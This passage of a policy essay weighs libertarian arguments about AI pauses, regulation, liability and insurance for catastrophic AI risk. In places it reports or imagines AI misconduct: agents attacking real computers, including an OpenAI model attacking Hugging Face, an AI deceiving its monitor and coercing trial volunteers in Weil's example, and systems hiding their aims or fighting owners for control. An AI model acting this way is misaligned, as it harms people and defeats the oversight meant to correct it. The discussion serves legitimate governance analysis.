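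American politics offers some support for this story. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. 1a3orn's own example is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970. Environmentalists fought for the law, but it now slows the replacement of fossil fuels because, in practice, it has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but none for many similar renewable ones.

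The economist John Cochrane concludes that governments should largely leave AI alone. A reader discussing his essay in *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI* agreed that detailed regulation would probably go badly, and so preferred an international pause, which demands less technical skill from officials. But a worldwide pause requires enough force to stop anybody who breaks it, whereas an agency that reads test reports needs a lot of expertise and very little force. Critics often accuse regulators of both incompetence and tyranny, but the charge of incompetence best fits detailed rules, and the charge of tyranny best fits a pause.

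### Policing the world's computers

Supporters of a pause usually say that only a few companies need watching and a treaty between the United States and China would be enough. Hanson doubts that this could last. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for the past four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. If the cost of building a dangerous system fell at the same rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years and $1,000 in six. At the slow end of his range, it would still fall to about $37 million in three years. Inspectors would soon have to visit ordinary businesses as well as giant data centres.

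There is also no natural line between AI and other software, and agencies tend to widen their own scope even when technology isn't changing. Hanson therefore sees a real risk that an AI regulator would end up overseeing most computing. He also considers a narrower rule that covers only the most powerful systems at any given time, but argues that if it slowed the leaders, others would catch up and the number of regulated parties would grow anyway. Many of those parties would be in countries that had not agreed to the rule. Existing global regulators can mostly only criticize, so a global AI regulator would need a new power to force compliance, which Hanson thinks amounts to a world government.

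Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, expresses the same fear in religious terms. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes four talks that the magazine found surprisingly libertarian. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* reports that Thiel told a New York Times columnist that people's default answer to every existential risk is "one-world governance". In his telling, the Antichrist takes over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon. The magazine Arc quotes him as saying that frightened people want peace so badly that they do not look closely at the terms, and they get an unjust peace and economic stagnation.

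Readers who do not share Thiel's theology can still accept his psychological claim, since people who expect to die do ask fewer questions about the powers their rescuers want. But he may also be relying on a low estimate of the danger. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of his reasoning by a member of the effective altruism movement, which he attacks, includes the premise that AI will not be transformative enough to pose such a large threat.

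Nuclear weapons are the obvious counterexample. People have feared a catastrophic nuclear war since 1945, and in 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The proposal failed, but treaties, inspections and threats have since kept the number of nuclear states to nine without a world government. Sceptics of the comparison answer that a bomb requires rare materials and large factories, whereas people can do AI research at home. That is true of some research, but leading models still need huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few factories can make. Some supporters of a pause would track those chips instead of policing software.

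Hanson's tenfold figure also has two weaknesses as a forecast. It measures the price of using AI, and the cost of training a new system may fall more slowly. More importantly, the price falls because thousands of researchers are working to lower it, so a pause that covered their work would slow the trend that Hanson expects to defeat the pause. The price would still fall, so he is probably right that enforcement would have to become more intrusive the longer a pause lasted.

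*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* defends state force more generally on the grounds that it comes from a few known sources, so people can learn the rules and avoid it. This works tolerably well in a decently run country, partly because people can compare their country with others and leave, but nobody could leave a world government.

### The ratchet effect

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government grew in the twentieth century mainly through wars and depressions. In each crisis the public demanded action and the government took new powers. Afterwards it gave some of them up, but it remained larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs called this the ratchet effect. He thought it happened partly because new agencies and the people who benefit from them defend their budgets, but more because people who have lived under emergency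 controls come to find them normal and object less the next time. For example, American employers still withhold income tax from wages, which Congress made them do in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, using a system that the young Milton Friedman helped to design.

Roger Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* applies a similar argument to AI. Bate writes for the Brownstone Institute, which grew out of opposition to Covid lockdowns. He used to assume that people would adapt to AI as they had to railways, but the pandemic changed his mind about institutions. In his account, officials facing an uncertain threat chose drastic measures based on worst-case models, treated dissent as immoral and rarely admitted mistakes. He fears that AI will be the excuse for "permanent emergency governance" of computing, research and information. He argues that private firms at least learn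 from lawsuits and lost customers, while officials who act to prevent a catastrophe get little such feedback because they can take credit for every disaster that does not happen.

The Covid record supports Higgs's view better than Bate's. Governments nearly everywhere lifted their lockdowns, and the United States ended its federal health emergency in May 2023. Higgs's theory predicts that some powers will remain, and with AI it matters a great deal which ones do. A lasting power to switch off anybody's computers would threaten political freedom, whereas a duty to report AI test results would be a nuisance.

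A pause could also become permanent without anyone planning it. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), by Matthew Barnett, gives the example of Germany, which responded to the 2011 Fukushima accident with a temporary moratorium on nuclear energy. The government shut its oldest reactors for what was meant to be three months, but they never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Barnett also notes that some philosophers have contemplated very long delays. Nick Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point could be worth waiting more than ten million years. The arithmetic is correct if civilisation could last a billion years, since 1% of that is ten million, but nobody now alive would gain anything from such a delay except protection from the risk itself.

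Katja Grace, who has led several surveys of AI researchers, finds this fear hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She argues that if AI is so valuable, people will not forget about it, and that the harm from regulating too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating too little. She is probably right that a pause would not last forever, but the German reactors show that it could last for decades. A worldwide pause might also be harder to end than a national ban, because voters would have no neighbouring country to envy for its use of AI. Her argument also assumes that future people would be free to change their minds, which those who fear tyranny doubt.

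Legislators can write an expiry date into a law, as Congress did with the surveillance power in section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001. Congress renewed that power repeatedly before letting it lapse in 2020, so an expiry date can work, but this one took more than eighteen years. A government could also prepare for a pause without imposing one. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, lists the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it as one of three things that safe AI development depends on, along with progress in safety research and in measuring risk. A reader of Higgs would reply that a government with the machinery for a pause will eventually use it.

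### How a pause could make AI more dangerous

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that engineers make things safe by building them, watching them fail and correcting the faults. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study before 2020, and she thinks their theories from that period were mostly useless or misleading. She argued that a pause would put them back in that position. Hanson likewise thinks people learn to control things mostly by trying to control examples of them.

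Events since 2023 partly bear her out. Researchers could not have studied a swarm of agents that launches its own cyberattacks by experimenting on GPT-4, the leading model when she wrote. Her argument is weaker against a pause that starts now, because researchers already have plenty of misbehaving models that they can neither explain nor reliably correct. Some people conclude that the best time to pause is the last safe moment, when the models available for study will be most advanced. *AI pause*, a post that argues for stopping as soon as possible, calls this reasoning questionable. Acting on it would require somebody to recognise the last safe moment before it passed.

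Another worry is that a pause would build up unused computing power, often called compute overhang. *Pause For Thought* explains that AI improves partly through better methods and partly through cheaper chips. If a pause stops developers from training larger models while chips continue to improve, AI can advance suddenly when the pause ends, leaving less time to notice problems. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. It would grow only 15% in six months and 32% in a year, so cheaper chips would cause a serious overhang only after a long pause. Companies that stockpiled chips during the pause would add to the overhang. A government could let developers scale up gradually afterwards, though Belrose doubts that politicians would manage this well.

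Other opponents of a pause predict that investment would dry up. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI now depends on a surge of investment, that a pause would scare investors away, and that restarting would be difficult. This conflicts with the prediction that money would pour into chips during a pause. A short pause with a fixed end would probably keep investors interested and create some overhang, while an indefinite one would risk the long stagnation that wolajacy fears.

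Research could also move abroad. In 1a3orn's scenario, a frightened Congress shuts down the American AI companies, and their researchers leave for countries such as India and Australia. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as before, but more of the work happens where people care least about safety. A critic of Belrose's post called this kind of argument a "giant straw man", because supporters want a national pause only as a stopgap until there are international rules. That is a fair reply, but the critic accepts that a national pause would let research move abroad, and an international pause would need some of the enforcement powers that Hanson fears.

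Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute opposes an AI pause. He argues that defenders need the most capable models to find security weaknesses first, while criminals can make up for weaker models with more labour. Londoño (2026), *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, appeared in August 2026, after Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a pause. Sanders cited tests in which models had attacked real computers, and a Stanford team that had used AI to create new viruses. Londoño replied that the viruses infect bacteria and could help against drug-resistant infections, and that people had given the models internet access by mistake in the Anthropic and Meta tests. He considered OpenAI's case more serious because its model attacked the company Hugging Face in ways the testers had not foreseen. He wants developers to take loss of control seriously and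 build better test environments.

This argument is persuasive if attackers can ignore the pause. If the pause binds everyone, it also limits the models that criminals can eventually obtain. And if the attacker is an AI that has escaped its developer's control, an even more capable model might also escape.

Londoño's diagnosis also helps the other side, because accidentally connecting a test machine to the internet is the sort of mistake people make in a hurry. That suggests an answer to a complaint in Palladium, where *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* says that supporters of a slowdown cannot explain how going slower would lead to more care. A commenter on Hanson's post expected such foolish mistakes to account for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race.

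### States that build what they forbid

Governments also develop and buy AI, especially for war. Opponents of regulation expect politicians to restrict private AI while exempting their own armed forces. A politician benefits from a military advantage this year, while most victims of extinction would be foreigners or people too young to vote. Nuclear technology followed this pattern. Governments regulated civilian power stations so strictly that the industry stagnated in many countries, yet they built tens of thousands of warheads. If they treat AI the same way, regulation would delay its medical uses without restricting the most dangerous ones.

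Campaigners for AI safety might encourage the government to build AI itself. Palladium raises the question of what would happen if they convinced the American government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies. A government that believed both claims might well decide to build it first, in secret and with few outsiders checking the work.

But armies are already adopting AI without waiting for anyone to regulate the companies. And if a private company builds a superintelligence, its government can buy or seize it, so leaving the companies alone would not keep superintelligence away from the state. Somebody who fears a military AI project has a reason to want a law or treaty that binds governments too, though the difficulty is that governments would have to enforce it against themselves.

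### When regulation saves lives and loses freedom

A libertarian who supports some AI regulation has published an example of an argument that should change a supporter's mind. In the example, without regulation, superintelligence arrives in ten years, with a 90% chance that it kills everyone and a 10% chance that the head of a technology company leads humanity into utopia. Regulation delays it by another ten years and raises the chance of successful alignment to 20%. But with the state in charge, there is a 75% chance that success leads to an authoritarian dystopia. The chance of a good outcome is then 25% of 20%, or 5%, compared with 10% without regulation.

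| Outcome | Without regulation | With regulation |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | 90% | 80% |
| People survive under a dictatorship | 0% | 15% |
| People survive and prosper | 10% | 5% |

In this example, regulation doubles the chance of survival but halves the chance of a good outcome. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the risk of dictatorship after success under regulation were 50% instead of 75%, the two policies would be equally good. The example also assumes that a chief executive with a superintelligence would never become a dictator. If that risk were also 75%, the chance of a good outcome without regulation would be only 2.5%, and regulation would double it.

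The example treats life under a dictatorship as no better than extinction. Anyone who values such a life at more than a third of a good outcome should prefer regulation even with the original numbers, while those who think it worse than extinction have even more reason to refuse regulation. The ten extra years also have value, especially to people with a 90% chance of dying at the end of the first ten.

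By the same reasoning, the strength of the case depends on the size of the risk. Suppose that regulation would eliminate the danger from AI, and that permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction. Regulation is then worth accepting if it is less likely to bring tyranny than AI is to cause extinction. The highest acceptable chance of tyranny is 90% for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 90%, 10% for someone who puts it at 10%, and 0.38% for someone who shares the superforecasters' estimate. Real regulation would remove only part of the risk, so these limits would be lower. For people who think catastrophe is possible but unlikely, fear of the state is therefore the best reason to oppose strong controls, but it is a poor reason for people who expect catastrophe. It is also a much weaker reason to oppose a reporting rule, which could hardly lead to permanent tyranny by itself.

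### Hanson's view of a future without people

A reader asked Hanson how likely human extinction was and how bad it would be. He replied that killing living things is bad, other things being equal, but that he sees a low chance of AIs killing all humans soon. He added that he highly values a successful AI civilisation even if it has no humans in it. He has long argued that people should regard such AIs as their descendants.

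Hanson's points about falling costs, expanding agencies and world government do not depend on this belief, but it matters when he weighs them against the danger. Suppose regulation would reduce the value of the future by 1%. If human extinction would destroy all of that value, regulation is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. If an AI civilisation would preserve 90% of the value, extinction would destroy only a tenth as much, so regulation would have to cut the risk by more than ten points. It cannot do that if the risk is only 5%. Readers who reject Hanson's belief can still agree with him about regulation if they think the risk is very low. If they think it is 5% or 10%, his doubts about regulators may not be enough to justify opposing it.

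The word "successful" also needs examination. People who worry about misalignment expect an AI to have more or less accidental goals, and there is no particular reason to think it would create a civilisation that Hanson or anyone else would admire. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) criticises a related belief among utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total happiness they produce. He warns that they might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

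Libertarians who argue from rights have a simpler reason to reject Hanson's belief. They hold that people own themselves, and that an owner does not have to give something up just because somebody else would use it better.

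## Liability, insurance and decentralised defence in place of regulation

Some libertarians accept that AI might kill everyone, but would rather rely on damages, insurance and better defences than on a regulator. On the libertarian view, people own their lives, so these libertarians conclude that an AI company should pay for putting lives at risk, just as it would pay for damaging people's houses.

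### Paying before the disaster

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, described a version of this idea in 2023, calling it "apocalypse insurance". He starts from the saying that a man's right to swing his fists ends where somebody else's nose begins. He imagines a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust, threatening a child's health. The parents could send mercenaries to close the factory, but the neighbour might hire mercenaries too. Soares thinks it would be better to bill the neighbour for the damage. If the bill is high enough, the neighbour will look for another metal or find a way to contain the dust.

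A person may cause more damage than he can pay for, which is why people buy insurance. Suppose that each of a hundred people has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what he owns. On average one of them will, and if everyone puts a tenth of his wealth into a common fund, it will cover the damage. Soares thinks society should require such insurance because, in his view, someone who keeps the winnings from a gamble and leaves the losses to strangers is in effect stealing from them.

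Ordinary insurance does not work for human extinction, however. Any insurer would sell a cheap policy against it, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares concludes that a developer must pay in advance, to every person whose life it puts at risk. He compares this to aircraft, which have a tiny chance of crashing into the houses below. A strict libertarian could charge airlines a tiny sum for that risk, giving them a reason to build safer planes. AI developers would owe vastly more, and Soares wants them to stop until they can pay it.

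Ideally, Soares would enforce this without violence, through an agreement not to trade with anyone who fails to cover the risks they create. But he doubts that the world could organise such a boycott, and he advocates a worldwide shutdown of AI development, enforced by states. He regards this as a last resort and does not expect governments to do it well. He turns to them because they have managed something similar before, with nuclear weapons.

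Some libertarians reject Soares's argument because they deny that creating a risk violates anybody's rights. Murray Rothbard wrote that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may use force against it, since vague fears about the future could excuse any tyranny. This rule protects people from officials who act on imagined threats, but it seems too strict. One of Soares's readers imagined a neighbour who stacks dynamite against the boundary fence and insists that it is only for decoration. Most people would allow the family next door to act before he lit the fuse.

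The same reader extended the argument to a neighbour who builds a nuclear reactor at home with good intentions but poor precautions. He suggested that private inspectors with a reputation for strictness could approve such projects, and that a reasonable person would leave an approved reactor alone. An AI company is more like the reactor builder than the man with the dynamite, because it means no harm but its neighbours have only its word that its precautions are good enough.

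### What the premium would cost

A lawsuit can't take more from a company than it owns, so the threat of one gives the company too little reason to prevent harms larger than that. This is known as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company with $500 billion in assets has a 1% chance of killing a million people. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, and the expected loss is 1% of that, or $100 billion. The company can lose no more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. If it could remove the danger by spending $20 billion, everyone else would want it to, but its shareholders would be better off taking the chance.

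A fair premium closes the gap because it equals the probability of the disaster multiplied by the whole loss. One reader of Soares's essay worked out an example using the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% risk by 2100. The reader valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, about $2,000 trillion. The premium is then $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year for 77 years. The AI industry could probably afford that. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend more than $300 billion between them on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI.

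If the risk is 10% over ten years, which is roughly Hubinger's estimate, the premium is $200 trillion. That comes to $20 trillion a year, or about two-thirds of US annual output. No industry could pay that much, so the rule would amount to a ban under Hubinger's estimate, rather than the heavy tax it would be under the superforecasters' estimate.

The premiums also depend on the value placed on the world. Twenty years of output comes to $250,000 for each of eight billion people, and the reader admitted that this left out the value of the lives themselves. Using the American figure of $10 million a life makes every premium forty times as high.

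| Risk of extinction | Yearly premium, world valued at 20 years of output | Yearly premium, at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% by 2100 | $26 billion | $1 trillion |
| 0.38% by 2100 | $100 billion | $4 trillion |
| 3% by 2100 | $780 billion | $31 trillion |
| 10% within ten years | $20 trillion | $800 trillion |

At the higher valuation, the bill for even the sceptics' 0.1% risk would probably end AI development. At the lower one, each person alive would receive about $12.50 a year if the risk were 0.38%, and $2,500 a year if it were 10% over ten years. The reader also noticed that anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, and wondered whether this was too close to a Pascal's mugging. This result is at least a reason to ignore risks that nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand.

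### Objections to apocalypse insurance

Since so much depends on the probability, somebody has to choose it. Soares suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet real money on future events. But a person who bets on extinction and wins cannot collect. Instead, the doubter can pay the believer now, and the believer repays more if the world survives. Ignoring ordinary interest, someone who expects extinction with a probability of 10% should be willing to repay up to $111 for every $100. At 0.38%, they should be willing to repay up to $100.38, a difference too small to separate from ordinary interest and doubts about whether the borrower will repay. A market might therefore reveal a large, near-term risk but not a small one.

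Without a market price, a lawmaker or judge would have to set one. One reader, writing as a hardline libertarian, objected that this would give officials the discretion that libertarians want to take away. An official who may charge people for harm they have not yet caused could use that power against many activities that a free society should allow.

Another difficulty is that some people would refuse any price. A reader said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but no amount would be enough if he already had $50 million. If everybody has to agree, one rich person could stop AI for the whole world. Legal systems usually avoid this by letting a court set the compensation, whether or not the victim would have accepted it. That is reasonable for the risk from a passing aircraft, but at a 10% risk of death it amounts to the compulsory purchase of people's lives, which a libertarian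 who argues from rights could hardly accept.

A developer might also promise to pay later. In one reader's example, OpenAI plans to build a superintelligence, keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest. To cover its premium, it raises humanity's share from 90% to 91%. One percent of the universe is worth much more than $100 billion a year, so OpenAI has nominally paid in full, but the danger is unchanged. Soares allows this by letting developers borrow against their future success. Yet forbidding it could block a project with a 0.38% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of creating a utopia because the developer lacked cash. One compromise would be to make developers give everyone tradable shares immediately. The price at which people sold them would then indicate how far investors believed the promise.

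Someone also has to deal with a company that refuses to pay or stop. One reader asked who would jail the researchers, and suspected it would be a state under another name. A boycott would hurt a company that depends on outside customers and chip suppliers, but it would do little against a government or a company whose AI had made it self-sufficient. Classical liberals can use the courts, which they already accept, but anarcho-capitalists depend on the boycott working.

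Many libertarians also distrust the word "externality", because people can apply it to almost anything. One sceptic gave the examples of banning hamburgers because of climate change and banning gay sex because God might send a hurricane. Defenders of apocalypse insurance replied that a carbon tax would only make the hamburger slightly more expensive, and that the hurricane claim is false. Their reply works only if people agree about cause and effect, or trust a court to settle disputes about it. AI risk falls between the two examples, because its proposed causes are physical and many specialists take them seriously, but nobody can measure the risk from a model as they can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide.

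Finally, some losses would not violate anyone's rights. AIs might gradually take every job and outbid people for land and energy through lawful trade. Strict libertarians think no one is owed compensation for losing to a better competitor. People who owned land or shares could live on the income, though one critic doubted that they would keep their property for long against much cleverer AI salesmen.

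### Charging for near misses

Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes a policy that avoids some of these problems by applying only after an AI has caused some harm. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden leap in which an AI improves itself until nobody can stop it. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, and he wanted a policy that would help a great deal if he was wrong and have few drawbacks otherwise.

He argues that the full disaster requires many things to go wrong together. The AI has to improve itself very quickly, develop different goals, hide the change and overpower its owners. Partial failures should be much more common, as when an AI tries to deceive its owners and fails. These near misses leave victims who can sue and companies that can pay. If companies have to pay more for closer misses, they will work hard to avoid them, and much of that work should also make the full disaster less likely.

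Hanson would hold the owners strictly liable, which means that they pay for the harm however careful they were. Courts already apply this rule to unfamiliar dangers such as dynamite and pet tigers, where it is hard to say how much care is enough. He would also make owners buy insurance, and would calculate the damages with a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount the owner pays and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum, added so that even a very small harm costs the owner a substantial amount. F is a number greater than 1, and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven of the conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole other people's property. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

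Hanson does not set values for M and F. Suppose that M is $1 million and F is 2, and that an agent with a wide range of tasks deceives its owners, steals data and does $9 million of harm. Four of the eight conditions apply, so the owner pays ($1 million + $9 million) × 2^4, or $160 million. If all eight applied, the owner would pay $2.56 billion. With F set at 3, the damages would be $810 million for four conditions and about $66 billion for eight. The formula makes damages predictable only after someone settles the value of F, which people would dispute partly because they disagree about how likely catastrophe is.

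Yudkowsky said of foom liability that he "could see it actually helping" if the whole world enforced it. One reader, in a reply also called *foom liability*, at first took the plan for a near-total ban on advanced AI, but on reflection preferred it to a pause. The reader suggested that the most ambitious companies should carry insurance against $10–100 billion of damage. People on both sides of the argument about risk have been willing to support the proposal, which is rare.

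Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, develops the idea in more detail in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from the premise that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts can still charge for those disasters indirectly through punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss. When a system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a huge one, the company would pay for the huge risk as well.

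Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it has trouble finding volunteers, it tricks and pressures people into taking part, and it deceives the AI meant to monitor it. A hundred people fall ill and each suffers $100,000 of harm, which makes $10 million in ordinary damages. The court then finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims receives another $20 million.

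The sum in this example is right only if a lawsuit was certain to follow. Suppose instead that there was only a 10% chance of a small failure that led to court. The company would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To make it expect the full $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion. But Weil estimates in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan 2024) that insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion, enough to cover about a thousand deaths. If near misses are rare enough, the awards needed would be impossible to pay.

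Weil is sceptical of Hanson's formula. He finds it arbitrary to weight all eight conditions equally, and he points out that a condition such as self-improvement can be partly met. Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil accepts more discretion so that damages can follow the actual risk. He thinks juries can assess that risk after hearing experts from both sides, and that their mistakes will do little harm as long as they don't consistently lean one way. A jury also knows how the system failed, which a regulator writing rules in advance does not.

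This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows the probability, because every policy on AI risk, including doing nothing, depends on some estimate of it. Weil also argues, in the spirit of Hayek, that a regulator has to know both how dangerous a system is and what would make it safer, whereas a court has to estimate only the danger and can leave the company to work out how to reduce it. Strict liability also rewards the company for inventing new precautions. Under the more common negligence rule, a company can escape liability by taking the usual precautions, which may not work for advanced AI.

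The scheme's worst weakness is that a catastrophe might come without any near misses. A system clever enough to hide its aims until it could win would cause no earlier harm for the courts to act on. Weil admits this, and also that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do nothing to prevent large ones. The incidents of 2026 are mildly reassuring about near misses, since today's agents misbehave in ways that people notice. They are less reassuring about the future, because near misses would disappear if systems became good enough at deception.

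### What courts and insurers can do now

David Sacks's view that fear of lawsuits already makes AI companies careful has support in the American government. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that safety was best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, 2026). But American law may not make them liable, because the main federal law against hacking requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly entered a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

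The law professor Paul Ohm told the Senate that reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). A former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit still would not bring a charge under current law. Another lawyer thought that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, because every company now knows what agents can do. It is also unclear how courts in civil cases would divide the blame between the company that built a model and the business that used it (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Weil warned that an agent might do something that would send a person to prison, yet nobody would be responsible under current law.

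*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make them liable even if they had taken reasonable care, which is close to what Hanson and Weil want.

Courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that they should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1. But in 1993 the Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. Weil uses the same reasoning, but a company planning its safety budget could not count on a court to follow it, so Weil would like legislatures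 to set the rules in advance.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, complains that people on the "technolibertarian right" call for liability, which he supports, and then use it as an argument against regulation. He cites the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out to Sacks that somebody has to pass new laws or work out how the old ones apply. Cuban is right that liability requires some effort by the state. But a statute that assigns liability gives officials much less power than an agency that decides who may build AI, so a small-government advocate can consistently support the statute and oppose the agency.

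Regulation can also undermine liability, because judges sometimes conclude that federal rules bar lawsuits. Weil would prevent this by having any new AI law state that it does not bar such suits. Bessent, who has a similar worry, refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for AI companies, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

Insurance could make developers bear some of the cost of a disaster before it happens. Weil would require them to buy more cover as their models became more dangerous, and to withhold any model whose risks they could not cover with insurance or their own capital. An executive who thought the danger was imaginary would then have to convince an insurer, which has reason to be cautious. Weil concedes that this is partly regulation, since an official has to decide how much cover each model needs. He rejects the approach Congress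 took to nuclear power in 1957, which capped the industry's liability and left the public to bear the rest. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI safe.

Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes them pulling back and proposes policies to create a working market for AI insurance. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests that the leading AI companies could insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Each company would then lose money when a rival's carelessness led to a claim, and would have the expertise to notice such carelessness. Public choice theorists would add that the owners could use those standards to keep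 out new competitors.

### Hackers and the makers of their tools

Other libertarians resist extending liability this far. In Reason, Tosin Akintola argued on 9 October 2026 that people should not blame AI companies for what hackers do with their tools. He was responding to a report that AI executives expected a major cyberattack within six to twelve months and feared that the public would turn on them. His main example is a hacker who used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Code to target South Korean banks. He notes that bank hacking is not new, and fears that anger over such attacks will lead to sweeping federal powers, including the power to shut down powerful AI systems under a proposed law.

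The long-standing principle behind this is that the person who commits a crime is responsible for it. Congress applied it to guns in 2005, when it barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over crimes that people commit with their products. If the maker of a general-purpose tool had to pay for every crime that involved it, nobody could afford to sell one.

Akintola does not defend AI companies in every case. He accepts that a lack of malice "doesn't excuse negligence" when the companies' own agents break into computers, and he mentions a lawsuit that a nonprofit brought against OpenAI in September under California's hacking law. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people often confuse two questions: what criminals will do with AI, and who is accountable for what AI agents do. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (2026), he separates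 the two and asks the companies to propose a legal framework for the agents.

The two libertarian camps could therefore agree to make a company pay when its carelessness leads its agent to attack somebody, but they disagree about what the company did wrong. For Akintola's side, the wrong is the harmful act, so the toolmaker is responsible only if it was careless. Hanson and Weil would make whoever created the danger pay, even if they were careful and most of the danger never materialised. The difference matters most when a criminal uses a model to cause a catastrophe. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists modified one of its freely downloadable models to build a biological weapon.

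Akintola's rule makes sense for bank robbery, because the police can catch robbers and the losses are limited. It is much weaker for an engineered plague. A terrorist who kills a million people cannot pay the damages and may not mind dying, so the threat of punishment hardly affects him. The company is the only party that a court can influence before the attack.

### Defence without a central controller

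An alternative to changing what AI companies do through liability is to accept that some of them will fail and try to make everyone else harder to hurt. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain for digital money and contracts that no single company controls, proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that favour defenders over attackers. Unlike many accelerationists, he thought that AI might kill everyone, but he agreed with them that technology had made life much better and that giving governments control over AI was dangerous.

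Buterin argues that people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a weak central government without being easy to conquer. Modern equivalents would include cleaner indoor air, fast vaccine production, early detection of new viruses and software that can be proved free of certain faults. He would also develop tools that help people judge what is true without appointing anyone to decide for them.

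Defences such as cleaner air can work without everyone's cooperation. Suppose an attacker releases a new virus and each infected person infects three others. If filters and ultraviolet lamps halve transmission, that number falls to 1.5 and the epidemic still grows. If masks and rapid tests then cut transmission by another 40%, it falls to 0.9 and the epidemic dies out. These measures can work even if each is imperfect and nobody knows who the attacker is or whether AI helped him.

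Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reached a similar position from within the AI safety field. In 2025 she borrowed a distinction from Virginia Postrel, who edited Reason in the 1990s. Postrel's "dynamists" trust decentralised experiment and correction, while her "stasists" want to control where society is going. Toner noticed that many AI safety proposals were stasist, because they relied on a few trusted organisations and on keeping AI away from everyone else. She thought this was dangerous in itself and called for a dynamist way to make advanced AI safe, though she didn't claim to have a complete one.

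Toner's most practical idea is the "adaptation buffer". When a leading company first builds a model with some dangerous ability, few others can afford to copy it, but the cost soon falls. Toner would use the time before it falls to prepare, rather than try to stop the ability from spreading. If costs fall as fast as Hanson estimates, copying the ability will be a thousand times cheaper within three years. That is enough time to repair a lot of vulnerable software, but probably not to refit the world's buildings with air filters.

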